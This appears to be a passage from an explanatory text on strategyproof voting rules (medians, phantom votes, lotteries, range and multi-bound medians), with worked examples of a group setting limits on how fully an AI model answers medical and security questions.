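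The probabilities make the rule truthful. If the user at 90 reports 100, the midpoint moves 5 points closer to their peak, but the highest report moves 10 points away from it. The midpoint is twice as likely to be picked as the highest report, so the two effects cancel. If this user reports less than 90, the possible ceilings only move further away.

No truthful lottery has a ratio below 1.5. Suppose two people have peaks of 40 and 60. Their distances from any bound add up to at least 20, so at least one of them must expect a distance of 10 or more. Suppose it is the person at 60. If they report 80 instead, the lottery's result must still be at least 10 points from 60 on average, or they would gain by lying. Now suppose their peak really is 80. The best bound is then 60, which is 20 points from both peaks. Each point the result moves away from 60 adds a point to the greatest distance, so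 that distance averages at least 30, or 1.5 times the best.

The lottery's better worst case does not make it a better rule for most groups. Its ratio is exactly 1.5 whenever people disagree. The median's ratio is lower when the median falls in the middle half of the range, so the lottery is better for the worst-off person only in lopsided groups, where the median falls outside the middle half. For the seven people, the middle half runs from 30 to 70. The median's greatest distance is 50, compared with an average of 60 for the lottery, and its total distance is 160, compared with an average of 225.

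The randomised rule also protects less well against lying than the median does. Chan and colleagues call its property truthfulness in expectation, which is weaker than ordinary strategyproofness. The cancellation above requires each person's loss to grow at a steady rate with distance. If the loss for the user at 90 is instead the square of the distance, honesty gives an expected loss of 2,400, and reporting 100 lowers it to 2,237.5. Under the median, this user could not gain by lying. People might also object to setting a safety limit by a draw that gives a one-in-four chance of the loosest ceiling anyone asked for.

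### Between the total and the worst case

An organiser may care about everyone's distance but give extra weight to large ones. The family of costs

(|x₁ − y|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − y|ᵖ)^(1/p)

does this, where y is the bound, the x's are the peaks and p is at least 1. With p = 1 it is the total distance. As p grows, the largest distances dominate, and in the limit only the greatest one counts.

*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2014) proves that the median's ratio is 2^(1−1/p) and that no deterministic truthful rule has a lower one. To find the median's ratio, the proof pairs the lowest peak with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, so that the median lies within every pair. For two people a distance d apart, the median does worst at one end, where the pth powers of their losses add up to dᵖ. At the midpoint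 they would add up to 2(d/2)ᵖ. Dividing the first sum by the second and taking the pth root gives 2^(1−1/p). The proof that no deterministic truthful rule has a lower ratio uses the same two-person argument as the factor of 2.

The table compares this limit with the median's actual ratio for the seven people.

| p | Worst case for the median | The seven people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total distance) | 1 | 1 |
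| 2 | 1.41 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| No limit (greatest distance) | 2 | 1.25 |

A lottery can improve on the median's worst case when p = 2, and Feigenbaum and colleagues cite an earlier one with a ratio of about 1.21. But for every whole number p above 2, they show that no lottery in a large class improves on the median's worst case for groups of every size. The class includes every rule that picks among the reports and the best bound with fixed probabilities.

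### Unequal stakes

All these ratios weight a point of distance equally for everyone. The median can do far worse when some people have much more at stake, because it takes only each person's peak into account.

Suppose m + 1 people want 0 and lose 1 for each unit of distance, while m people want 1 and lose s for each unit. The median is 0, which costs the second group sm in total. A bound of 1 would cost the first group m + 1. If s is large enough for 1 to be the better bound, the median's loss is therefore

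sm / (m + 1)

times the best possible. This grows without limit as s grows. With seven people and a stake of 10, the factor is 7.5.

The same thing happens when a narrow majority wants a high ceiling and a minority fears serious harm from it. With the original seven peaks, if each affected person loses 10 times as much per point as anyone else, the median of 60 produces a total loss of 970, compared with 350 for a ceiling of 20. A group much smaller than half needs a larger stake to produce a loss like this. If one person in a hundred wants 0 and the others want 100, the median is the better choice until that person loses more than 99 times as much per point as each of the others.

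No other rule that uses only peaks would solve the problem either. In the group with four people at 0 and three at 100, the people who don't get their favourite bound could be the ones with an enormous stake, and peaks don't show how large anyone's stake is. But if nobody's stake is more than s times anybody else's, the total loss under the median is at most s times the total loss under the best bound. The median is therefore tolerable when stakes differ a little, but may not be when some people face mild annoyance and others serious injury.

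An organiser who can estimate stakes from outside evidence, such as injury records, can use a weighted median and fix the weights in proportion to the estimated stakes before the vote. If the weights are correct, this minimises the total loss. If each weight is within a factor of 2 of the true stake, the total loss is at most 4 times the minimum.

If the heavily affected people reliably want low ceilings, the organiser could choose a lower report than the median. But if stakes are in fact equal, this can increase the total distance. For seven people, the total can be as much as 4/3 times the minimum with the third-lowest report, 5/2 times with the second-lowest and 6 times with the lowest.

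### Proportional fairness

Evenly spaced phantoms protect minorities without requiring an estimate of the stakes. If five people want 100 and two want 0, the median of their votes is 100, but adding evenly spaced phantoms lowers it to 71.4, so the two people move the result in proportion to their number.

Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, turn this into a guarantee for every possible group. Take any k of the n participants, and let r be the gap between the lowest and highest peaks among them. On a scale from 0 to 100, *proportional fairness* requires the bound to be within

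100(1 − k/n) + r

of each of their peaks. Larger and more united groups get stronger protection. Aziz and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms are the only strategyproof rule with this property. Part of the reason is easy to see. If k people want 100 and the rest want 0, proportional fairness forces the bound to 100k/n, and under a phantom rule that bound is one of the phantoms, so the formula fixes all of their positions. The theorem assumes that people mind a miss equally in either direction, though Jennings and colleagues have a similar result without that assumption.

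The guarantee is weak for a small group. The two affected people have peaks 10 points apart, so the rule guarantees them only a ceiling within 81.4 points of each peak, which allows any ceiling below 91.4. The rule actually sets the ceiling at 57.1, barely below the median. In the example with unequal stakes, evenly spaced phantoms reduce the loss factor for seven people from 7.5 to 4.7, but it still grows without limit as s rises.

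How much proportional fairness worsens the outcome depends heavily on the measure. Suppose six people want a ceiling of 0 and one wants 14.3. The median is 0, with a total distance of 14.3. Evenly spaced phantoms put the ceiling at 14.3, which raises the total to 85.7, six times as much. For n people, the worst-case ratio for total distance is n − 1, so it grows with the group. But nobody in the example is more than 14.3 points from the ceiling under either rule. Aziz and colleagues prefer to measure each person's utility, which is 100 minus their distance on this scale. Total utility is then 685.7 at the median and 614.3 with the phantoms, a ratio of only 1.12. The worst ratio for a group of any size is about 1.21, and no proportionally fair rule has a lower worst-case ratio, even if it isn't truthful.

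They also study a weaker protection, which only keeps the bound from being too far from anyone's preferred value. For seven people, it puts three phantoms at 14.3 and three at 85.7. The ceiling can then be at most 85.7 points from anyone's preferred ceiling, and the worst-case utility ratio falls to 1.14. As the group grows, the ratio approaches 1, but the largest possible distance between the bound and someone's preferred value approaches the full length of the scale.

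### Guarantees for named groups

Proportional fairness protects any cluster of people. Aziz and colleagues contrast it with work by Zhou, Li and Chan on groups that the organiser names beforehand, such as developers, users and affected people.

One natural aim for named groups is to keep the worst-off group's average distance from the ceiling small. At the median of 60, the developers are 15 points away on average, the users 13.3 and the affected people 45. A ceiling of 45 would be best by this measure, with averages of 30, 21.7 and 30. The truthful rule we met earlier, the median of the three group medians, sets the ceiling at 60, so the worst-off group's average distance is 45, which is 1.5 times the best possible.

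This rule's worst-case ratio is 3. Let V be the worst-off group's average distance from the best possible bound. At least half of each group's members are at least as far from that bound as their group's median is, so every group median is within 2V of it. The median of the group medians is therefore also within 2V. Choosing it adds at most 2V to each group's average distance, which was at most V, so no group's average exceeds 3V. The worst-case ratio doesn't depend on group sizes.

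Total distance can increase much more. If the developers and the affected people each have one representative who wants 0, they outvote 98 users who want 100, because each group has equal weight regardless of its size. The total distance is then 9,800, compared with 200 with a bound of 100.

The ordinary median is truthful for individuals, but not when each group sends one delegate who reports all its members' peaks and wants to minimise their total distance from the bound. This is another reason to take medians within groups. Suppose a developers' delegate represents people who want 0, 100 and 100, and a users' delegate represents two people who want 0. The median of all five peaks is 0. If the developers' delegate claims that all three members want 100, the median moves to 100 and the members' total distance falls from 200 to 100.

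Procaccia and Tennenholtz describe a remedy due to Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia. The organiser replaces every peak in a group with that group's median, then takes the median of the whole list, so larger groups count for more. No delegate or coalition of delegates can gain by lying, and the total distance is at most 3 times the smallest possible. No truthful rule that doesn't use randomness can guarantee a factor below 3.

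The worst case resembles gerrymandering. Suppose one delegate represents 51 people, of whom 26 want 0 and 25 want 100, and the other delegates represent 49 people who all want 100. The first group's median is 0, and it counts 51 times, so the ceiling is 0. Only 26 of the 100 people wanted this, and the total distance is 2.8 times what it would be with a ceiling of 100. An organiser who wants to minimise total distance should let people report for themselves if they can.

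Picking one group at random, with probability proportional to its size, and using its median lowers the ratio somewhat. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (Cheng and Zhou, 2015) reports a ratio of 3 minus twice the smallest group's share of the people, which is 2.43 for our groups of two, three and two. But delegates can now gain by colluding. Procaccia and Tennenholtz give an example in which two delegates both do better by pretending to agree on a compromise, because this avoids the lottery.

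### Predicting the best bound

Since 2022, researchers have tried to get below the factor of 2 for the worst-off person by giving the rule a prediction of the best bound, for instance from a model trained on earlier votes. They judge such a rule by its *consistency*, the ratio it guarantees when the prediction is correct, and its *robustness*, the ratio it guarantees however wrong the prediction is.

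The simplest rule adopts the prediction and ignores the reports. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (2025), which uses a related measure of fairness, notes that this rule has a consistency of 1 but unbounded robustness. The same is true when the measure is the greatest distance. If everyone wants 0 and the prediction is 70, the rule gives everyone a loss of 70, whereas choosing 0 would give no loss.

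A better rule uses the prediction only if it lies between the lowest and highest reports. Otherwise it picks the report nearest to the prediction. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction*, call this rule MinMaxP and credit it to earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues. Let η be the prediction's distance from the best bound, divided by the greatest distance at the best bound. The rule's ratio is

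1 + min(1, η).

For the seven people, the best bound is 50, and the person farthest from it is 40 away. A prediction of 60 has an error of η = 0.25 and gives a ratio of 1.25. The ratio is 1 with a perfect prediction and 2 with a very inaccurate one, the same as the median's.

Chan, Lin and Wang prove that no truthful deterministic rule has a lower ratio at any level of error. They also show that, among such rules that treat everyone alike, MinMaxP is the only one with a consistency below 2 and bounded robustness. For the main step of the proof, suppose the prediction of 50 is correct but the rule picks 60. As in the proof of Moulin's theorem, the outcome stays at 60 if every report above 60 moves down to 60 and every report below 40 moves up to 40. The prediction is still correct, but the greatest distance from a report to the outcome is now 20, whereas picking 50 would make it 10, so the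 consistency is 2.

The organiser can hedge between trusting the prediction and ignoring it by using the left-right-middle rule with probability q and MinMaxP otherwise. The ratio is then 1 + q/2 with a perfect prediction and at most 2 − q/2 with a bad one. With q = 1/2, that is 1.25 and at most 1.75. Chan, Lin and Wang cite a proof by Balkanski and colleagues that no truthful lottery offers a better trade-off. They add that once η may be as high as 1/2, no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3/2. The left-right-middle rule achieves 3/2 without any prediction.

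These guarantees cover only the worst-off person. If six people want 0, one wants 100 and the prediction is 100, MinMaxP sets the ceiling at 100. The total distance from what people want is then 600, six times the total at the median. A prediction can't improve the total, because the median already minimises it.

An organiser might also want to disregard a few extreme participants, so that one person reporting 100 doesn't count as the worst-off. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) proves that predictions then stop helping, because any deterministic truthful rule with a consistency below 2 has unbounded robustness, meaning there is no limit on how badly it can do when the prediction is wrong. For example, if six people want 0, the seventh wants 100 and the prediction is 50, MinMaxP sets the ceiling at 50. With the seventh person disregarded, a ceiling of 0 would have given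 the other six exactly what they wanted.

Walsh (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, argues that we should consider the lowest utility as well as the greatest distance. If two people want 0 and 100, moving the ceiling from 50 to 100 doubles the greatest distance but reduces the lowest utility from 50 to 0. Walsh designs rules with adjustable parameters, which give up some accuracy when the prediction is right in order to be more robust when it is wrong.

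MinMaxP can be useful even without a forecast. If the organiser enters 50 as the prediction, nobody can end up more than 50 points from the ceiling, whereas the median can leave someone 100 points away. The worst-case ratio is still 2, but only because the rule can miss the best bound in groups whose members are fairly close together.

With a real forecast, the choice of forecaster matters a great deal. MinMaxP is the same rule as placing all the phantoms at the prediction, so the forecaster has as much power as someone who chooses the phantoms. The company that trains the model probably has the most data for the forecast, but it also has its own preferred ceiling.

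## Proofs for a permitted range with two ends

A ceiling stops the model from answering risky medical questions too fully, but a model that refuses every question also stays below it. The group may also want a floor, to stop the model from being too cautious. Each participant then reports a *range*, from the most cautious behaviour they accept to the least cautious. Suppose the seven people keep their ceilings and add these floors.

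| Participant | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | 0 | 10 |
| Affected person | 0 | 20 |
| User | 30 | 50 |
| User | 20 | 60 |
| Developer | 40 | 70 |
| Developer | 50 | 80 |
| User | 50 | 90 |

### Voting on each level separately

A majority vote on every level of the scale can go wrong by permitting two separate pieces of the scale and forbidding the part between them. Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, gives an example with three people who accept the ranges (1, 6), (2, 3) and (4, 5). Levels between 2 and 3 have two supporters, and so do levels between 4 and 5, but levels between 3 and 4 have only one.

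Miller is a legal scholar who studies how courts judge behaviour by a community's standards. He points out that a court that counted opinions level by level might find it defamatory to call someone a moderate but not to call them a liberal or a conservative.

The *median-of-ranges rule* avoids this by taking the median of the lower ends and, separately, the median of the upper ends. In Miller's example the lower ends are 1, 2 and 4 and the upper ends are 3, 5 and 6, so the result is (2, 5). For the seven people, the rule gives a range from 30 to 60.

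This rule can permit levels that most people reject. For example, only two of the seven people accept a level of 35. The two affected people find it too full, and the three people with floors of 40, 50 and 50 find it too cautious, but the rule permits it because neither objection has a majority. Miller defends this by arguing that a community should forbid something only if enough people object to it for the same reason. Otherwise a jury could find every statement defamatory, with some jurors objecting that it is too far left and others that it is too far right.

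Voting level by level would have worked for this group, because a majority accepts every level from 50 to 60 and no others. The median-of-ranges rule fits this group less closely, but it produces a single range for any group.

### Why honesty is safe

The proof needs a definition of single-peaked preferences over ranges. Miller takes his definition from Block and from Farfel and Conitzer, who showed that the median-of-ranges rule is strategyproof. A range lies *between* two others if its lower end is between their lower ends and its upper end is between their upper ends. A person has single-peaked preferences if they have one favourite range, their peak, and like any range between the peak and another range at least as much as that other range.

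The user whose peak is 30–50 must therefore like 30–60 at least as much as 20–70. The definition does not restrict how they compare 30–60 with 20–50, each of which is off by 10 points at one end. They may mind a wrong ceiling far more than a wrong floor, or the reverse.

The proof uses the same menus as the one for a single bound. The other six people's floors are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50 and 50, so this user can put the floor anywhere from 20 to 40. The others' ceilings are 10, 20, 60, 70, 80 and 90, so the user can put the ceiling anywhere from 60 to 70. If the user answers honestly, they get the value on each menu nearest their peak, which is a floor of 30 and a ceiling of 60. A lie can only move an end further from their peak in the same direction, or away from a peak it already matched. The honest outcome is therefore between the peak and any outcome a lie could produce, so the user likes it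 at least as much as the result of lying.

With the median of a single bound, a group of users also can't all gain by misreporting together, but with the median of ranges they sometimes can. An outcome of 30–60 puts the ceiling 10 points too high for the user who wants 30–50 and the floor 10 points too high for the user who wants 20–60. If both report 20–50, that becomes the outcome, which corrects those bounds but puts the floor 10 points too low for the first user and the ceiling 10 points too low for the second. Both gain if the first cares more about the ceiling and the second cares more about the floor.

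They have to trust each other, though. If only one of them keeps the agreement, that person gets a range with both ends wrong, and the one who broke it gets exactly the range they wanted. Secret reports make it easier to break the agreement without being caught.

### Width and efficiency

If nobody reports a range wider than k, the outcome is no wider than k. Each person's ceiling is at most their own floor plus k, so the median ceiling is at most the median of these sums, which is the median floor plus k. Similarly, the outcome is never narrower than the narrowest report. The seven ranges are between 10 and 40 points wide, and the outcome is 30 points wide.

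When the number of people is odd, the rule is also efficient, and *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that it is the only efficient, anonymous and strategyproof range rule. The paper also proves that no rule has all three properties when the number is even.

The range 30–60 is efficient for the seven people because any change to it makes at least one of them worse off. Suppose somebody proposes raising both ends. At least four people have floors of 30 or less, and at least four have ceilings of 60 or less, so at least one of the seven belongs to both groups. Raising either end takes the range further from what that person wants. The same argument applies to lowering both ends, widening the range or narrowing it.

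With an even number of people, the count can fall one short. Suppose two people want 0–30 and 10–20, and the rule takes the lower of the two middle reports at each end. The outcome is 0–20. Both may prefer 5–25 if the person who wants 0–30 cares more about the ceiling and the other cares more about the floor. Other ways of choosing between the middle reports have similar problems, so it helps to invite an odd number.

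### Endpoint rules and tolerance

The median-of-ranges rule belongs to a family that Miller calls *endpoint rules*. The designer fixes two whole numbers, p and q, both at least 1, and the rule takes the p-th lowest lower end and the q-th highest upper end. In the example, a level is permitted if at least p people don't find it too cautious and at least q people don't find it too full.

| p | q | Range for the seven |
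|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0–90 |
| 2 | 2 | 0–80 |
| 3 | 3 | 20–70 |
| 4 | 4 | 30–60 |
| 3 | 5 | 20–50 |
| 5 | 3 | 40–70 |

Miller requires that p + q be at most n + 1, where n is the number of people, because otherwise the floor could be above the ceiling. Let F be the p-th lowest floor. At least n − p + 1 people have floors of F or more. Each person's ceiling is above their own floor, so at least n − p + 1 ceilings are above F. The q-th highest ceiling is therefore above F if q is at most n − p + 1, which is equivalent to Miller's condition.

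Without it, there may be no permitted level. For example, if p and q are both 5, and four people want 0–10 while three want 80–90, then the fifth-lowest floor is 80 and the fifth-highest ceiling is 10.

Under this condition, a group must choose which end of the range to be strict about. If five of the seven must accept a level as not too full, at most three can be required to accept it as not too cautious. A group that fears dangerous answers more than needless refusals could choose p = 3 and q = 5, which gives a permitted range of 20–50.

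Miller interprets the rules with p = q as degrees of tolerance. With p = q = 1, the range includes everything that anyone accepts, which he considers the most liberal rule. The median is the most democratic, since a majority sets each end. The liberal rule can also permit levels that nobody accepts. If one person accepts (2, 3) and another accepts (4, 5), the result is (2, 5), which includes 3.5.

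Extreme tolerance can also be inefficient. Suppose each of the seven people judges a range by adding up how far its two ends are from the ones they want. A range of 10–80 is then better than 0–90 for four of them and equally good for the other three. Letting the most permissive person set the ceiling is a more serious drawback for a safety limit.

### Which range rules are strategyproof

Miller proves that a strategyproof rule must set the two ends separately, so that nobody's reported ceiling can affect the floor. Suppose one person keeps their reported floor at 30 but raises their reported ceiling from 50 to 70, and the group's floor moves from 35 to 40. If that person truly wants 30–70 and cares almost entirely about the floor, an honest report gives a floor of 40, but reporting 30–50 gives 35, which is closer to what they want. If the two possible group floors were 25 and 40, on opposite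 sides of 30, some people with single-peaked preferences would prefer 25 and would also report a ceiling of 50 instead of 70.

Each end is therefore a separate vote on one number, and Moulin's theorem on phantom votes applies to both. Miller shows that an anonymous range rule is strategyproof exactly when the designer can describe it with n + 1 *phantom ranges*. Their lower ends act as phantom votes on the floor, and their upper ends as phantom votes on the ceiling. An endpoint rule puts each phantom end at the top or bottom of the scale.

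Endpoint rules are the only anonymous, strategyproof rules for which, whenever everyone shifts their range by the same amount, the outcome shifts by that amount too. This condition is not always desirable, because it rules out using phantoms as a regulator's cap.

A range can also express what people judge acceptable rather than what they prefer, as in Miller's legal setting. For example, an affected person might consider an answer at level 40 acceptable but prefer that the model stop at 10. If asked what is acceptable, this person may lie by reporting 10, and the proof does not rule this out. The organiser should therefore ask which range people want the group to adopt.

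Miller has a separate argument for endpoint rules that doesn't depend on preferences. It requires that if everyone becomes more tolerant, so that each new range contains the old one, the group's range must still include every level it permitted before. It also requires that renumbering the scale without changing its order leave the decision unchanged. Together with anonymity and a technical condition on small changes, these conditions again allow only endpoint rules.

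### Asking yes-or-no questions

People may find it hard to work out both ends of a range. LiCalzi and Yasar (2026), in *Vocabulary aggregation*, credit Farfel and Conitzer with the suggestion of asking about particular cases instead.

An organiser can find the median floor by repeatedly cutting the scale in two and asking how many people have floors at or above the dividing point. Two of the seven people have floors of 50 or more, so the median is below 50. Four have floors of 25 or more, so it is at least 25. Three have floors of 37 or more, so it is below 37. If floors and ceilings are whole numbers from 0 to 100, seven questions are always enough to find the median floor, and seven more are enough to find the median ceiling.

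If the questions continue until one number is left, answering honestly is the best response to other people's honest answers. A person's answer matters only if it tips the majority, and answering honestly each time leads to the floor on their menu nearest their peak. But people can learn from later questions how the majority answered earlier ones. For example, if a question about 25 follows one about 50, most people answered no to the first. If some people change their later answers because of this, others may gain by misleading them.

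Stopping early can give people another reason to lie. After the first two questions, the organiser knows only that the median floor is between 25 and 50, and might choose the midpoint, 37.5. But the user whose floor is 30 may prefer a floor that is much too low to one that is slightly too high. If this user falsely answers no to the question about 25, only three people answer yes, and the floor becomes 12.5, the midpoint of 0 and 25. Someone who minds both kinds of error equally has no reason to do this, since 37.5 is closer to 30 than 12.5 is.

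The organiser can avoid the problem by publishing the short list of possible floors and asking people to choose between them. The user would then truthfully choose 12.5 over 37.5. The median is strategyproof on a short list too, as long as people's preferences over it are single-peaked.

LiCalzi and Yasar study a version in which everyone labels the same set of examples. Suppose the organiser shows the seven people sample answers at levels 10, 25, 45, 65 and 85, and they label each one too cautious, acceptable or too full. The user who wants 30–50 labels the samples at 10 and 25 too cautious, the one at 45 acceptable, and those at 65 and 85 too full. Their floor must therefore be between 25 and 45, and their ceiling between 45 and 65.

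The organiser sorts these gaps and takes the middle one for each end. For the whole group, the floor is also between 25 and 45 and the ceiling between 45 and 65. The group therefore permits level 45, forbids levels 25 and below and 65 and above, and leaves the rest undecided. More samples can narrow the gaps without reversing anything already settled, as long as people label them consistently. This method also spares people from interpreting numbers on an artificial scale.

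### People who care about the width or the centre

The definition of single-peaked ranges requires that moving one end closer to its ideal never make a person worse off. This condition fails for someone who cares how wide the range is. Suppose the user whose ideal range is 30–50 builds a product around the model and mainly wants predictable behaviour, so they want a range 20 points wide. If they report honestly, the outcome is 30–60. If they report 40–50 instead, the median floor rises to 40 and the outcome is 40–60, which is 20 points wide.

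The same user might instead care about the centre of the range, because they expect typical answers to fall there. Their ideal centre is 40, but honest reporting gives a centre of 45. By reporting 20–50, they can get 20–60, whose centre is 40. They gain by lowering their reported floor, whereas a user who cares about the width gains by raising it.

A person who cares about the ends as well as the width can still have a reason to lie. Suppose this user loses 1 for each point by which either end is wrong, and w for each point by which the width is wrong. If the user reports honestly, the loss is 10 + 10w, because the ceiling and the width are both 10 points off. If the user reports 40–50, the loss is 20, because both ends are 10 points off and the width is right. Lying therefore gives a smaller loss whenever w is above 1.

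No one has established how common such preferences are. Miller considers legislators who set a range within which an agency may act, and writes that their preferences may be single-peaked in this sense, "though this remains to be shown". It seems plausible that people have separate concerns about the two ends for medical answers, because too much detail and too many refusals do different kinds of harm. This is less plausible for a time window in which an AI system may book a trip, since people may care about the window's length as much as its start.

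### Ends and widths together

An organiser who thinks people care about width could ask for it directly. Each person would report a lower end and a width, and the rule would take the median of each. But this can give a different range from taking the median lower end and the median upper end.

Endriss, Novaro and Terzopoulou (2022), in *Representation Matters*, illustrate the conflict with three people scheduling an afternoon meeting. At first they want to meet from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 2 to 3. The median start time and median end time give a meeting from 2 to 3. The third person then switches to 4 to 5, and the same rule gives 2 to 4. The meeting is now an hour longer, although nobody has changed the length they want. Using the median start time and median length would have kept the meeting at 2 to 3.

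The way the question is asked can therefore change the outcome even when everyone answers honestly. If the seven people report the centres and widths of their ranges, the medians are 40 and 30, which give a range of 25–55 instead of 30–60. An organiser who wanted a lower ceiling could get one by asking for centres and widths.

Endriss and colleagues ask whether any rule avoids this by being able to work either from the two ends separately or from the lower end and the width separately. They also require the rule to adopt any lower end, upper end or width that everyone reports. They prove that on a scale with finitely many levels, even just two, only dictatorships qualify.

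On a continuous scale, if small changes in the reports can cause only small changes in the outcome, the rules that qualify are weighted averages. They qualify because the average upper end minus the average lower end always equals the average width. But as with a single bound, people can gain by exaggerating their reports unless one person has all the weight.

Miller's argument that a strategyproof rule must treat the two ends separately applies equally to the lower end and the width. A rule that was strategyproof both for people who care about the two ends and for people who care about the lower end and the width would have to meet both requirements. By the results of Endriss and colleagues, any such rule that respects unanimous reports must be a dictatorship. The organiser therefore has to decide which kind of preference is more likely and design the form for it.

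### More than two boundaries

An AI policy may need several categories instead of one permitted range. For example, the group could decide where on a 0 to 100 scale of how dangerous a question is the model should answer normally, answer with a warning, or refuse. These three categories need two cut-offs, and a policy with more categories needs more.

LiCalzi and Yasar extend Miller's results to any number of ordered categories. In their example, three professors turn exam scores into the grades F, D, C, B and A. One wants cut-offs at 20, 40, 60 and 80, another at 10, 20, 30 and 50, and the third at 30, 45, 55 and 70. The medians of the four cut-offs are 20, 40, 55 and 70.

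They prove that a strategyproof rule must set each cut-off separately, if preferences are single-peaked in the same sense as before. If the rule is also anonymous and adopts any cut-off that everyone agrees on, each cut-off is a median with phantom votes. The designer may use different phantoms for different cut-offs, but the phantoms must not decrease from one cut-off to the next, or the cut-offs could cross.

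If the rule must also raise a cut-off whenever everyone raises theirs, it has to set each cut-off at the report with a fixed rank, counting from the lowest. The ranks also must not decrease from one cut-off to the next. Miller's condition on p and q is the case with two cut-offs, because the q-th highest report is also the (n + 1 − q)-th lowest.

With an odd number of people, if more than half put a stretch of the scale in the same category, taking the median always leaves it in that category. LiCalzi and Yasar prove that no other choice of ranks guarantees this.

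But a category can disappear even if most people use it. Suppose three people divide the scale of how dangerous a question is at 50. One wants normal answers below 50 and warnings above it, another wants normal answers below and refusals above, and the third wants warnings below and refusals above. Two of the three use warnings, but the median puts both cut-offs at 50, so the model answers normally below that point and refuses above it. Every other fixed-rank rule also loses a category here, because 50 is the only place where anyone divides the scale. Averaging would keep all three categories, with warnings from 33.3 to 66.7, but would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

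## Proofs for several bounds decided together

An AI system usually has more than one bound. Suppose the seven people must also set a ceiling on how fully the model answers questions about breaking into computers, again from 0 to 100.

| Participant | Medical ceiling | Security ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | 10 | 30 |
| Affected person | 20 | 0 |
| User | 50 | 80 |
| User | 60 | 40 |
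| Developer | 70 | 50 |
| Developer | 80 | 100 |
| User | 90 | 70 |

The *coordinatewise median* takes the median separately for each bound. Here it gives a medical ceiling of 60 and a security ceiling of 50, a pair none of the seven asked for.

### When separate medians are safe

The argument for the two ends of a range also applies to two ceilings. The user who wants a medical ceiling of 50 and a security ceiling of 80 can put the first anywhere from 60 to 70 and the second anywhere from 40 to 50. By reporting honestly, the user gets the closest available values, 60 and 50.

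Honesty is therefore this user's best choice if their preferences are single-peaked on each scale and *separable*, meaning that their ranking of the levels of one ceiling doesn't depend on where the other ceiling is. They may still care ten times as much about one ceiling as about the other.

Some people's preferences won't be separable. Someone might feel that a generous ceiling in one field makes up for a strict one in the other. Suppose the same user mainly wants the two ceilings to add up to 130, as their ideal pair does. If the user reports honestly, the total is 110. If they report a medical ceiling of 70 instead of 50, the ceilings become 70 and 50, for a total of 120. The medical ceiling is now further from the user's ideal, but they care more that the total is closer to 130.

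Taking a separate median for each bound also requires the possible outcomes to form a box, meaning that any value of one bound can go with any value of the others. Spending caps that must add up to a fixed total don't form a box, because raising one cap means lowering another.

Under these conditions, few other rules are strategyproof. As Jia recounts, Border and Jordan proved in 1983 that for a broad class of separable preferences, any strategyproof rule that adopts a point when everyone reports it must decide each bound separately, with phantom votes. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti reached a related result in 1993. Both results rely on the fact that two people with the same peaks can care about different bounds. If a report on security could shift the medical ceiling, someone who cared only about medical answers might misstate their view on security.

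### An outcome that three people would all change

Suppose three people set ceilings on a model's medical, security and legal answers. Each wants full answers in one field and none in the other two, so they report (100, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100). On each bound, two of the three reports are 0, so the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model refuses to answer in any of the three fields.

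*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example on a scale from 0 to 1 and suggests that an equal split is more desirable. If each person's loss is the *Euclidean distance* from their peak (the square root of the sum of the squared gaps), everyone loses 100 at (0, 0, 0) but only 81.6 at (33.3, 33.3, 33.3), so all three would prefer to switch.

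When people vote on a single bound, no other outcome is better for everyone than the median, and no group can misreport together so that all its members gain. The coordinatewise median of several bounds lacks both properties, since these three people could all gain by agreeing to report 33.3 for every ceiling.

The example depends on how people combine the gaps. If they add them up, each person's loss is 100 at (0, 0, 0) and 133.3 at the equal split, so nobody wants to switch. Euclidean distance makes one large gap worse than several small ones with the same sum. When losses add up, the coordinatewise median minimises the group's total loss because it minimises the total for each bound separately. No alternative could then help one person without hurting another.

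With Euclidean losses, the problem arises only with at least three bounds or an even number of people. Jia cites an older result that, for two bounds and an odd number of people, the coordinatewise median is the only rule that is anonymous, strategyproof and efficient.

### How large the loss can be

In the example with three ceilings, the total Euclidean distance is 300 at the coordinatewise median and 244.9 at the equal split, a ratio of 1.22. For many years the best general limit was √d, where d is the number of bounds. It follows from two facts:

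1. The coordinatewise median minimises the total of the added-up gaps.
2. Added-up gaps are never smaller than the Euclidean distance and never more than √d times as large.

The total Euclidean distance at the median is at most the sum of the gaps on each bound, added up over all voters. That sum is no larger at the median than at any other point, where it is at most √d times the total Euclidean distance, with d the number of bounds. So the total Euclidean distance at the median is at most √d times the total at any other point, which is about 1.41 times for two bounds and 10 times for a hundred.

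Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, prove that the loss doesn't in fact grow like this. For any number of people and any number of bounds, the ratio is at most

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55.

Gravin and Jia fix the median and the best point, then look for the arrangement of people that makes the median worst relative to the best point. The only constraint linking the people is that, on every bound, as many must lie on one side of the median as on the other, so they can work out the worst position for each person separately. They also construct groups whose ratio approaches 1.55 as the number of bounds grows, so nobody can lower the limit much further.

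Similar limits hold for a family of distance measures, from the sum of a person's gaps, where the ratio is 1, to the person's largest gap alone. The limit never exceeds 3. A group with dozens of bounds therefore loses little more from separate medians than a group with two, provided everyone measures their loss in the same way.

### Whether another anonymous rule could do better

The ratio of 1.41 for two bounds can arise with four people. They want (90, 50), (10, 50), (50, 90) and (50, 90), and for each bound the organiser takes the lower of the two middle reports. This gives (50, 50), which is 40 away from what each person wants, for a total distance of 160. The total distance from (50, 90) is 113.1, and 160 divided by 113.1 is about 1.41.

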